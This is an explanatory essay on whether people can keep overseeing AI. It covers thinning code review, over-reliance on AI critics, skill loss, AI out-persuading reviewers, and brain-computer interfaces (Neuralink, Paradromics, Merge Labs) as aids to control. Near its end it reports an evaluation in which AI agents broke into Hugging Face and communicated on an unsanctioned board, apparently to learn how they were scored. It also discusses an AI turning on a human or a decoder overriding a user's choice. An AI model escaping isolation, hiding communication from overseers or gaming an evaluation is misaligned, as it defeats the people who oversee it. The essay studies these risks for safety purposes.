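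Oversight has to succeed repeatedly too. If every failure is permanent and each round of oversight independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of still being in control drops below half after 14 rounds. An overseer who halved the failure rate would extend that to 28 rounds. The extra time helps if people use it to make the systems safer, but otherwise it only postpones the loss of control.

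### Reviewing at a company that doubled its output

Researchers decide how much time reviewers get in an experiment, but companies have to decide how much reviewing to pay for. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineering productivity with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are merged) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

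| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. So the extra work went mainly to automated reviewers and silent approvals. A silent approval may follow a careful reading or a glance, so the records can't show whether control was effective or only nominal.

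Some measures of quality hardly changed. The company merged nearly the same share of pull requests, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the merge rate alone is weak evidence, since a more lenient review would also let changes through. Reversals and bug fixes reflect only the errors somebody noticed. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or the human comments had never caught many bugs, or undetected bugs remain in the code.

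Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, and allowing for size, those written by AI were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the company set its target, they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge. The data also don't suggest, then, that reviewers simply approved AI's work without scrutiny. Human review became thinner across the whole company because there was so much more to review.

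The evidence about output is stronger than the evidence about review. The study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues whose use did not change. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with use. But developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. The changes in review are only trends at one company, which was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on AI tools. The study also didn't compare AI-assisted reviewers with unassisted ones, so it doesn't show how much an AI critic helps a person who has time to use it.

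Some public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. When a pull request showed no detectable use of AI, someone other than its author reviewed it about 80% of the time. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and later fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests made by a person and an AI together closed without explicit review. Projects approved these changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little ownership of the code than when they came from core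 members. The opposite was true of changes written by people alone.

### Relying on the critic too much

An AI critic points the reviewer to possible errors, which helps when it is right. If it misses an error, she may be less likely to find it than if she had read everything herself. If it reports a bug that doesn't exist, she may change something that was correct. McAleese and colleagues recognised the second danger. Training reduced the rate at which CriticGPT invented bugs, but the rate remained high.

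One reply is to use independent critics. If two critics each miss 20% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of errors will get past both. If the second misses half of the errors the first misses, 10% will get past both, and if they miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing. Independence is hard to get. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in the study all started from the same partly trained model, so the critic may have shared some of the weaknesses of the system it was checking. A critic from another company might be better, but the two companies' models could still make similar mistakes if they were trained on much of the same text. A reviewer could also write down her own view before opening the critique, which takes time but gives her something to compare it with.

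Audits with planted errors can show whether the review is working. When an AI is right 99% of the time, 1,000 decisions contain about ten errors, and nobody knows which ones they are. An auditor who secretly adds 20 known errors can count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 14, her estimated detection rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If she catches 140 of 200, the range narrows to between 63% and 76%. The auditor also needs to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

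The CriticGPT study suggests how to plant errors well, since its contractors had to come up with bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed. The main difficulty is that a reviewer's score on planted bugs may not carry over to natural ones, because the study's planted bugs were more serious on average and harder for people to spot. An audit can also include only errors that somebody knows how to make. This limits audits of ordinary coding mistakes less than audits of a system that is better at the work than the auditors.

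### Losing the skill to check

AI assistance might also weaken the skills a reviewer needs when the assistant is unavailable or under suspicion. The best-known evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection system. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

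This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop, such as a difference in patients, season or workload. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and speculated that over-reliance was partly responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skill.

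The Norwegian trial found no such loss. After Pedersen and colleagues removed the software, the experienced endoscopists found polyps in 27.2% of procedures, compared with 28.3% at the start. The less experienced ones went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this difference almost vanished once the analysis accounted for who performed each procedure. The three with the lowest rates at the start did few of the final procedures. So the less experienced group hadn't measurably learned from the software either. The trial was small and not randomised, and it counted polyps by size, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas. Its confidence interval for the experienced group runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a modest loss of skill is compatible with both studies.

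How people first learn may matter too. In a retrospective study of only six endoscopists, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI performed better in later colonoscopies. Still, people could plausibly build skill by using a tool to see what they are missing, though not by using it to avoid looking.

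Reviewers could counter loss of skill by practicing regularly without AI. A company could give them some work with the critic switched off, score the results, and require more practice from anyone whose performance drops. In a hospital, the doctor could look first without help and then switch the software on to check for missed growths. None of the colonoscopy studies tested a schedule like this, so they don't show how much practice would be enough. Practice also preserves only the skill people already have, so even well-practiced reviewers will need help if AI's work has become too complex for an unaided person to judge.

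### When the assistant is persuasive

A reviewer who gets her information from an AI system also has to resist it when it is wrong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. In most of them, a participant rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI that was trying to change their mind, and rated it again.

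AI beat ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how well each of their earlier conversations had worked, and see what the AI would have said at any point. Coaching reduced AI's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but the debaters' own improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant.

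When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Its advantage seems to have come from the number of checkable claims it could fit into a conversation. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making more false ones.

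AI also persuaded people to give more money. In the final experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI's average effect on policy views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading is somewhat reassuring for politics but much less so for oversight, because a reviewer who is wrong for only ten minutes may approve the work in that time.

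These participants were online volunteers discussing public policy, and they had no duty to check anything. A professional reviewer might be harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, versus 7.0 among those who knew less). This suggests that better-informed overseers would have some protection, but not much.

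The simplest reply is to make the assistant write less and more slowly. But McAleese and colleagues found that when a critic lists more problems, it is more likely to catch a bug and also reports more false ones. A short critique is easier to resist but more likely to leave something out. A second AI that argues the other side would help if the reviewer can follow the exchange, but it also doubles the number of claims she has to assess. It may be more useful to require claims she can test. The reviewers in the CriticGPT study could run the code and see whether a bug appeared, however well the critic argued for it. Claims about what an AI system will do in untried situations are much harder to test, and the reviewer may have little except the argument to judge them by.

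## Neuralink and the argument from a faster connection

Speed gave the AI part of its advantage in those persuasion experiments, and Elon Musk's case for brain implants starts from a similar difference in speed. Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, argues that people risk losing control of AI and becoming useless beside it because they communicate with it too slowly.

Musk made the argument at the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017. Fortune (2017) quotes him predicting "a closer merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence", which would depend mostly on the speed of the connection, "particularly output". ITPro's *Elon Musk* reports that he put this speed at a trillion bits per second for machines and 10 for people. According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is convinced we need to become machines* (2017), he thought a fast interface to the brain could solve both the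 "control problem and the usefulness problem". He explained his reasoning more fully in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), an essay of about 38,000 words by Tim Urban, who interviewed him.

Musk's argument begins with the claim that people with phones and laptops are already cyborgs. He says that one person with a laptop can do more arithmetic than a skyscraper full of people with calculators, and that someone who leaves their phone at home misses it almost like a limb. He calls these devices a "digital tertiary layer" on top of two older ones, the limbic system (in his account, the source of basic drives) and the cortex (which thinks and plans). On this view, an implant would only improve a connection that people already use.

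That connection is slow mainly for output. People take in pictures and text fairly quickly, but they send information out by speaking or moving their fingers, and Musk points out that the move from ten-finger typing to two thumbs made this slower. Language also loses detail, because a speaker has to compress a thought into words and the listener has to reconstruct it. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he estimates that a person communicates less than one bit per second averaged over a day, since a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in that time. He says that for an AI that communicates at terabits per second, talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree". His estimate is loose, because a token usually carries more than one bit, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact figure.

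Musk told Urban that if the link is too slow, the AI will go ahead by itself, and that the more separate it is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them. In his view, a fast enough link would make the AI an extension of each user's will. Billions of people could have such an extension, which Musk considers safer than leaving AI with a few owners. In Axios' *Elon Musk* he describes the aim as a "democratization of intelligence" that would prevent governments and large corporations from monopolising it. He also doesn't want superintelligence to arrive long before the implants do.

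A faster connection wouldn't give an AI any reason to do what its user wants, though the premises about phones and slow thumbs are easy to accept. A passenger who has a perfect phone line to the driver still doesn't control the car if the driver ignores him. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav argues that an AI with aims of its own would have a reason to remove the human connected to it, since that human could interfere. Merging would then help only if the AI were already aligned, or at least weren't trying to achieve its goal as fully as possible. If it were already aligned, something other than the implant would have made it safe. The writer also looked for a written explanation of how merging would work and found none. Most versions of the idea amounted to faster interaction between a person and a computer.

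### The cortex as a clever servant

Musk's answer to why a smarter system would serve a slower one comes from his picture of the brain. He told Fridman that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system, yet spends much of its effort trying to make the limbic system happy. The limbic system produces urges for food or sex, and the cortex works out how to satisfy them. Phones and computers also help, for example through dating apps. On this view, AI could be the next layer, and humans would still have a use as a "source of will" even if AI did nearly all of the thinking.

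niplav calls the comparison "leaky", because the limbic system is not well described as "a more intelligent optimizer than the cortex with different goals". (An optimizer is a system that searches for the actions that best achieve some goal.) This puts the limbic system in the AI's place, whereas Musk puts the cortex there, so as worded the objection doesn't quite meet his argument.

In Musk's analogy, the smarter cortex serves the simpler limbic system. But these are parts of one body that grow and die together, whereas an AI system gets its aims from training and could outlast the person it serves. The brain may show that a smarter part can serve a simpler one when the two depend on each other and have largely the same aims, but developers would still have to create those conditions for an AI.

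Another question is which part of the person the AI would serve. Fridman objected that human will is more than limbic, since people also want power and want to relieve suffering. Musk replied that the desire for power is probably limbic too and that not everybody wants to relieve suffering, though he accepted that people have more cerebral goals, such as understanding the universe. Oversight depends heavily on these cerebral goals. Late on a dull afternoon, an overseer may feel an urge to approve everything and go home, and an AI that tried to make her limbic system happy would encourage her to do so.

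Urban could think of the AI as part of the person only for moments at a time. He imagined that when the AI solved a problem, its user would think "I got it", just as people say that they are hungry and not that their limbic system is. If the merge did feel like that, it would make oversight harder even if nobody used the implant to manipulate its user. People rarely check where their own thoughts came from, so an overseer who experienced the AI's suggestions as her own would have less reason to question them.

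### What the implant can do so far

Neuralink's first product, Telepathy, is much more modest than a digital layer of the mind. Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* describes an implant with 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the motor cortex, a part of the brain that helps control movement. The electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons. When the user imagines a movement, software uses this activity to estimate what they intended and moves a cursor. The implant does not send the user any information about what the computer is doing, so they still have to look at the screen.

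Noland Arbaugh, the first user, received his implant in January 2024. Vance recounts in *The Merge* that an accident in 2016 had paralysed him from the neck down, and that he operated a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. Within weeks of the operation, some of the threads retracted, which left fewer usable electrodes. Neuralink then changed how it processed the signals and reported that his performance improved. An implant could restore a good deal of causal power to someone in his position, including the power to press a Reject button. An overseer who can already use her hands would gain much less unless the implant were faster than her hands.

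Neuralink measures speed by having users select targets on a screen. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely targets conveys log2(1,024) = 10 bits, so a user who picks one correct target every second transmits 10 bits per second, minus a deduction for any mistakes. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays Neuralink's claims that able-bodied people typically reach 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse and that several participants have exceeded this range.

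Neuralink announced a new record in a blog post dated 1 October 2026. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that participant P15 reached 11.32 bits per second, up from the company's earlier record of 10.39. Neuralink says this exceeds the performance of most able-bodied people. The result comes from the company's own technical publication, and Chip.pl warns that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods. Taken at face value, the record is 13% above the top of the range for a mouse.

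The same work produced improvements that may matter more to users than the record. The signals an implant records change over time, so participants had spent an average of about 55 minutes a week recalibrating the software. Neuralink trained new software on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, and some participants went from calibrating for ten minutes a day to about ten minutes a week. In one experiment, a decoder about 20 months old still worked. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* adds that the company transferred a model from one participant to another with 99% of it unchanged, and that the model outperformed the second participant's existing software.

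In late November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial called LINK (Dent, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026). A pivotal trial gathers the main evidence for an application to sell a device. More than 30 people had received the implant in earlier studies in the United States, Canada and Britain. LINK will recruit American adults severely paralysed by ALS, a progressive disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Participants must have a reliable carer and little or no use of their hands, and should expect to take part for about 24 months (unwire.hk, *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦*, 2026).

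Antena 3's *Neuralink a primit aprobare în SUA pentru un implant* (2026), which relays a Newsweek report, points out that even a successful trial would not automatically let the company sell the implant. Neuralink would have to apply separately, and unwire.hk cites a US government commission's estimate that the review could take 12 to 18 months. The trial will assess safety, reliability, control of digital devices and independence in daily life, which are sensible measures for a medical trial but don't test whether the implant would help anyone supervise AI.

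Musk expected faster progress. In 2017 he told Urban that people with no disability might be able to use such an interface in eight to ten years (2025 to 2027), but that this depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked for disabled people. In 2024 he told Fridman that rates might reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit in five years. On 30 October 2026 he wrote that output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports a speed of 75 words per minute, which is slower than a good typist, for a prototype that turns brain activity into speech, and notes that the result has no scientific or regulatory certification.

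### Whether the limit is in the link or the person

Paradromics already claims much more than 11 bits per second. Its *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second for the Connexus implant, with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and says this rate is 10 to 20 times that in Neuralink's clinical trials.

Researchers played sequences of tones to sheep, recorded activity in the auditory cortex, and used software to predict which tones had been playing. They then calculated how much information the predictions contained about the real sequence. To demonstrate the result with text, they assigned five tones to each letter, so the software could convert the sheep's brain activity back into readable sentences.

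The information in those sentences came from the researchers' loudspeaker. The sheep did not compose the text, decide to send it or understand it, so the 200 bits per second measures how much information the device can recover from the brain. Paradromics presents the test as an engineering benchmark and agrees that it can't replace trials with users. The test shows that the electrodes need not be what limits a brain-computer interface. But the figure is hard to compare with Neuralink's, which comes from people choosing targets, because the sheep were only hearing tones.

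*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) argues that the main limit is in the person. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated the information rate of many human activities and repeatedly got about 10 bits per second. A skilled typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, so the typist transmits about 10 bits per second. To solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, a champion first has to memorise which of about 4 × 10^19 possible arrangements it is in, which takes 65 bits. The champion can do this in five and a half seconds, at a rate of about 12 bits per second. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second, but the brain discards nearly all of it.

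Zheng and Meister apply this to Musk's plan. They predict that a person with an implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second and might as well use a telephone. They agree with the figure Musk gave in Dubai, but they think the limit is in the brain, while he thinks it is in the connection. If Musk is right, a better connection would let existing thoughts out at a much higher rate, but if Zheng and Meister are right, it would be idle most of the time because the brain would not produce thoughts fast enough to use it.

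Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski (2025), in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, object that the figure leaves out much of what the brain does, including the fast and mostly unconscious processing that controls movement. This is a fair criticism of the figure as a measure of the whole brain. It does less to support Musk's argument about control, because an overseer needs to make deliberate judgements. However, some expert judgement, such as noticing an abnormal scan at a glance, may also be fast and partly unconscious.

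Other estimates are higher. Paradromics gives about 40 bits per second for transcribed speech, and a chart in Urban's essay lists thinking at 30. Some of the disagreement may come from different ways of counting bits. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry log2(27), or about 4.8 bits, and the typist would transmit 48 bits per second at the same typing speed. All of these estimates are still far below a megabit per second.

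Neuralink's results so far fit Zheng and Meister's view, since the best users are only slightly faster than people with a mouse. This is weak support, because people also need time to find the next target on the screen, and the company may still improve its electrodes and software. A person accurately composing their own messages at several times the speed of speech would be more informative. Musk's forecast requires this within a few years.

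### Sending commands and understanding what happened

Even if Musk is right about output, an overseer's decisions often contain very little information. The bookkeeper who has to approve or reject forty payments a minute sends at most 40 bits a minute, or two thirds of a bit per second. She can already send at least twelve times that with a mouse, but she lacks time to work out which answer to give. If a proper check takes her a minute to read and two seconds to answer, an implant that made the answer instantaneous would shorten the check by about 3%.

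Faster output would help more if she had to explain what was wrong with a rejected payment, because a richer and more exact message could save several rounds of correction. Speed also matters in an emergency. Urban gives the example of a driver whose brain begins to react to an obstacle before the arms move, so a car that took its commands from the brain could swerve sooner. An emergency stop for an AI system could work the same way. But Urban's driver swerves before realising what has happened. Such a reflex gives a person more causal power without any better understanding, which is fine for an obstacle in the road but risky if the AI can choose what looks like an emergency.

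Neuralink has tested a feature that lets a user think "Hey Neuralink" to have an agent carry out a task on the computer. The agent is based on Grok, the AI model from one of Musk's other companies. This could be very useful to someone who can't move or speak, but they still have to read the result, like everyone else, to check whether the agent did the task properly.

*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that screens already deliver information well because the visual system is good at absorbing words. An implant that only delivered the same words would leave the reader with the same work of making sense of them. To do better than a screen, it would have to connect new information with the person's existing beliefs and skills in the right way, and scientists are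 still far from knowing how the brain stores those. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that keyboards and mice are hard to beat for output. They don't claim that any of this is impossible, and they support research on human enhancement, but they do not expect enhancement to keep pace with AI.

Urban's essay supports this point, perhaps unintentionally. It describes several levels of access to knowledge stored online. At one level, a person gets a fact as soon as they want it. At the highest, they understand the material deeply, as if they had read *Moby-Dick* and formed opinions about it. The technologist Ramez Naam told Urban that the highest level would take a very long time to achieve, if it ever happened. An overseer would need something close to that level, because she could have instant access to every line of a program and still not know what the program will do.

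An incident from July 2026 gives an idea of how much reading could be involved. During a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. Assume that each contained 100 words and that an overseer reads 240 words a minute:

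70,000 × 100 ÷ 240 ≈ 29,167 minutes ≈ 486 hours

That is about twelve weeks of full-time work. If an enhancement doubled her reading speed, she would need 243 hours. Hiring a second reader would save the same amount of time without surgery. To finish within three eight-hour days, the company would need 21 ordinary readers or 11 enhanced ones. The actual reading time could be much longer, because files can be far longer than 100 words, or much shorter, because many messages may be repetitive.

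One fast reader does have an advantage over two slow ones. If a plan is split between two messages, two readers may each see something harmless. Implants could conceivably help here too, since Urban also imagines groups of people who think together directly, but for now people can share notes.

She also wouldn't have to read everything. Suppose that 1% of the messages, or 700, clearly reveal what the agents are doing. If she reads 500 at random, which takes about three and a half hours, she has a 99% chance of seeing at least one. If only seven messages are revealing, her chance falls to about 5%. Sampling would therefore detect widespread misbehaviour fairly quickly but would probably miss rare messages. An AI assistant could search for those, but then she would have to rely on it.

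Even someone who read every message might not understand why the agents behaved as they did. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers. A reader has to infer a motive like that from many messages and weigh it against other explanations, and reading faster only leaves more time to do this.

niplav suggests a use that would go beyond reading transcripts. A person connected to an AI system might follow its reasoning in real time and notice undesirable steps, including attempts to hide information. This would improve epistemic access directly. It would require an implant that sends information into the brain, and a way of translating the system's reasoning into something a person can follow. If researchers could do the translation, they could presumably show much of the result on a screen too.

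None of Neuralink's or Paradromics' results comes from an experiment in which implant users supervised an AI system, so the results don't show whether they would do it better than people with keyboards. It would be fairly easy to design an experiment in which implant users and keyboard users review the same AI work, with planted errors, for the same length of time. Because the current participants are paralysed, a fair first comparison might be with eye-tracking or voice control.

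### How much time a faster overseer gains

niplav's main objection allows that implants might make people better overseers. It holds that they would improve oversight only by a constant factor. If an implant makes a person twice as good at supervising AI, the advantage disappears once the AI has become twice as capable.

niplav makes the point in words, but it is easy to put as a formula. Suppose that an AI system's capability doubles every *D* months and that an overseer can cope until it reaches some fixed multiple of her own ability. An enhancement multiplies her ability by *k*. The system then has to grow by a further factor of *k* before it outruns her, and this takes log2(*k*) more doublings:

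time gained = *D* × log2(*k*)

The table uses an illustrative doubling time of four months.

| Enhancement | Factor *k* | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's rise from 10.39 to 11.32 bits per second | 1.09 | about two weeks |
| Twice as able | 2 | 4 months |
| From 10 bits per second to the 30 in Urban's chart | 3 | about 6 months |
| Ten times as able | 10 | about 13 months |
| From 10 bits per second to Musk's megabit | 100,000 | about five and a half years |

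Three of the rows equate a person's whole ability to oversee AI with their bit rate. That is far too generous, because someone who points at targets 9% faster does not understand an AI system 9% better. Even on that assumption, the gain grows slowly, since each additional four months requires another doubling of the overseer's ability.

There are other reasons to treat these figures only as illustrations. Nobody has measured a doubling time for "capability" as a whole. Researchers can measure, for instance, growth in the length of the tasks a system completes, but a system that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard to supervise. AI progress may also speed up or slow down. And Engels and colleagues' games suggest that the same increase in general ability can help an overseer a lot in one task and hardly at all in another, which a single factor *k* can't capture.

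Musk answered a version of this objection in 2017, when Urban pointed out that even a person with a perfect interface would think far more slowly than a computer. Musk agreed that greater bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem but called it "directionally correct", and asked why anyone would go in another direction. He was arguing that implants would be an improvement, which is a weaker claim than saying they would keep people in control.

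A better reply is that the overseer doesn't always have to keep up with the AI's growth. In the formula, her task gets harder whenever the AI improves. But if a company limits its agents to 1,000 important decisions a week, and each decision stays about as hard to check, a one-time doubling of the overseer's speed lets her give every decision twice as much attention for as long as the limit lasts. This depends on the company keeping the limit even when the overseer has become the bottleneck, and on the decisions not becoming harder to understand as the AI gets better at making them. The second condition is probably harder to meet.

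Even a few extra months could help researchers make AI safer, but AI developers might use the same implants. Suppose an AI system's ability doubles every four months and would surpass an ordinary overseer's after three doublings, or 12 months. If an implant doubles her ability, the system needs a fourth doubling, which gives her 16 months. But if implants also help developers shorten each doubling to three months, four doublings take 12 months and she gains no time. For this reason, niplav thinks widespread implants could have no net benefit unless they also made people wiser. A company could try to avoid the problem by giving implants only to safety researchers, though it would have to do so while it had a strong lead in the technology.

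After collecting the arguments on both sides, niplav raised an estimate of the expected value of brain-computer interface research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, but admitted not having thought much about that number. The research still ranked below other work, such as interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside an AI system. If interpretability succeeds, it could give an overseer the understanding that a faster connection does not provide, and she could read the results on an ordinary screen.

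## Merge Labs and the AI between brain and machine

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also argued in 2017 that people should merge with AI, but speed played little part in his reasoning. His essay *The Merge* says that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He thought superhuman AI was bound to arrive unless people destroyed themselves first, so he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system) and would fade into a side branch of evolution.

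Altman set almost no limits on what counts as a merge. He wrote that people could plug electrodes into their brains or all become close friends with a chatbot. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that friendship with a chatbot is not a true merge and that Altman has something far more radical in mind. The vagueness matters because neither friendship nor a wire ensures that a person and an AI have the same goals. Altman's solution is "one team" whose members all care about everyone's well-being. That would work, but it still requires solving the alignment problem, because the AI would have to care about people.

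Altman also believed that the merge had already begun. As evidence, he wrote that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He found it very hard to resist the algorithms, and had been addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. These examples fit poorly with the hope that a merge will keep people in control, because they describe technology controlling people. A system built to serve its user might be different, but then, as with Neuralink, its safety would come from how it was built rather than from the merge.

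### What Merge Labs plans to build

In January 2026, Altman and five co-founders launched Merge Labs to build brain-computer interfaces for the general public. Three of the co-founders, Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, are researchers in the field. Core Memory, which interviewed the founders, reports in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that the company raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* cites press reports that the deal valued the company at roughly $850 million, though OpenAI did not disclose the terms.

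Besides investing in Merge Labs, OpenAI promises to collaborate with it on "scientific foundation models and other frontier tools". OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that Altman co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. He sits on its board, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026).

Merge Labs wants to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. Electrodes give a clear signal from nearby neurons, but even the most aggressive current implants reach only a few millimetres into the brain, and they can damage it. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres. Norman told Core Memory that it can cover most or all of the brain at a resolution of 100 microns (a tenth of a millimetre), although a cube of cortex that size still contains dozens of neurons. Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026) explains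 that the method measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood flow that lag behind the activity. Merge Labs therefore hopes to add proteins to neurons to make each cell's activity detectable by ultrasound.

Nobody has yet shown that all of this can work together in people. The founders haven't said how the proteins would get into the brain, though Core Memory presumes gene therapy. No existing gene therapy could spread widely enough, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first devices might sit on the membrane around the brain, under the skull, so they might still need surgery. Alex Blania, another co-founder, said that "there's still a lot of scientific risk", and the company talks about its mission in terms of decades. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that another company, Bridge Neurotech, raised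 $13.5 million in October 2026 to read the brain with ultrasound and without surgery. This is evidence that investors find the method promising, but not that it can carry an overseer's decisions.

### From a brain signal to an action

OpenAI's announcement says that high-bandwidth interfaces will benefit from "AI operating systems" that can interpret intent and work reliably with "limited and noisy signals". This may be the announcement's most important sentence for the question of control, because if the signals don't fully determine what the person wants, the AI has to supply the rest. Infobae describes the challenge as reconstructing a person's intention without inventing it.

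Suppose the bookkeeper who approves an AI agent's payments uses such an interface. A rejection might reach the bank like this:

1. She decides to reject a payment and imagines the hand movement that stands for "reject".
2. The sensors record some of the resulting brain activity, mixed with noise.
3. A decoder estimates how well the recording fits each possible command.
4. An AI model combines this estimate with what it expects her to want, given the payment on the screen and her past decisions, and chooses the likeliest command.
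5. Software carries out the command and fills in the details, such as what to tell the supplier.

At the fourth step, the AI's guess can replace her choice. Suppose she approves 98% of payments, so the model starts with odds of 49 to 1 that she wants to approve this one. The recorded signal then favours "reject" by 4 to 1. Combining the two by Bayes' rule gives odds of 49 to 4 for approval, a probability of about 92%. The model therefore releases the payment, although she decided to reject it and the signal correctly favoured "reject".

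If the signal is never better than this, the model will approve every payment. It will match her intention 98% of the time, but every mistake will be a payment she tried to stop, and she will have no causal power over the outcome.

A clearer signal would help. If the recording favoured "reject" by 99 to 1, the model would calculate a 67% probability that she meant it. She could also repeat the command. If each attempt gives independent evidence of 4 to 1, three attempts give 64 to 1, just enough to outweigh her history of approvals. Or the designers could build the model to ignore her history. It would then misread one in five of her approvals and one in five of her rejections, so out of 1,000 payments it would block 196 that she wanted to approve and release four that she wanted to block. That might be reasonable if a bad payment does much more harm than a delayed one, but somebody has to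 make that choice deliberately.

Speech implants already combine a decoder with a language model. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay about AI in medical brain interfaces, describes one such system that records from 192 channels in 50-millisecond steps. A neural network turns the recordings into probabilities for each speech sound, and a language model turns those into sentences. The system produced 62 words per minute and got 23.8% of the words wrong. The language model helps a lot when two sentences sound alike and only one makes sense, but less when a person means to say something unusual.

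Later systems are much better. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS who used a speech and cursor implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, and kept a full-time job. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. When researchers asked him to say words shown on a screen, the implant got more than 99% of them right. In daily use, he rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, leaving more than 14,000 that he didn't.

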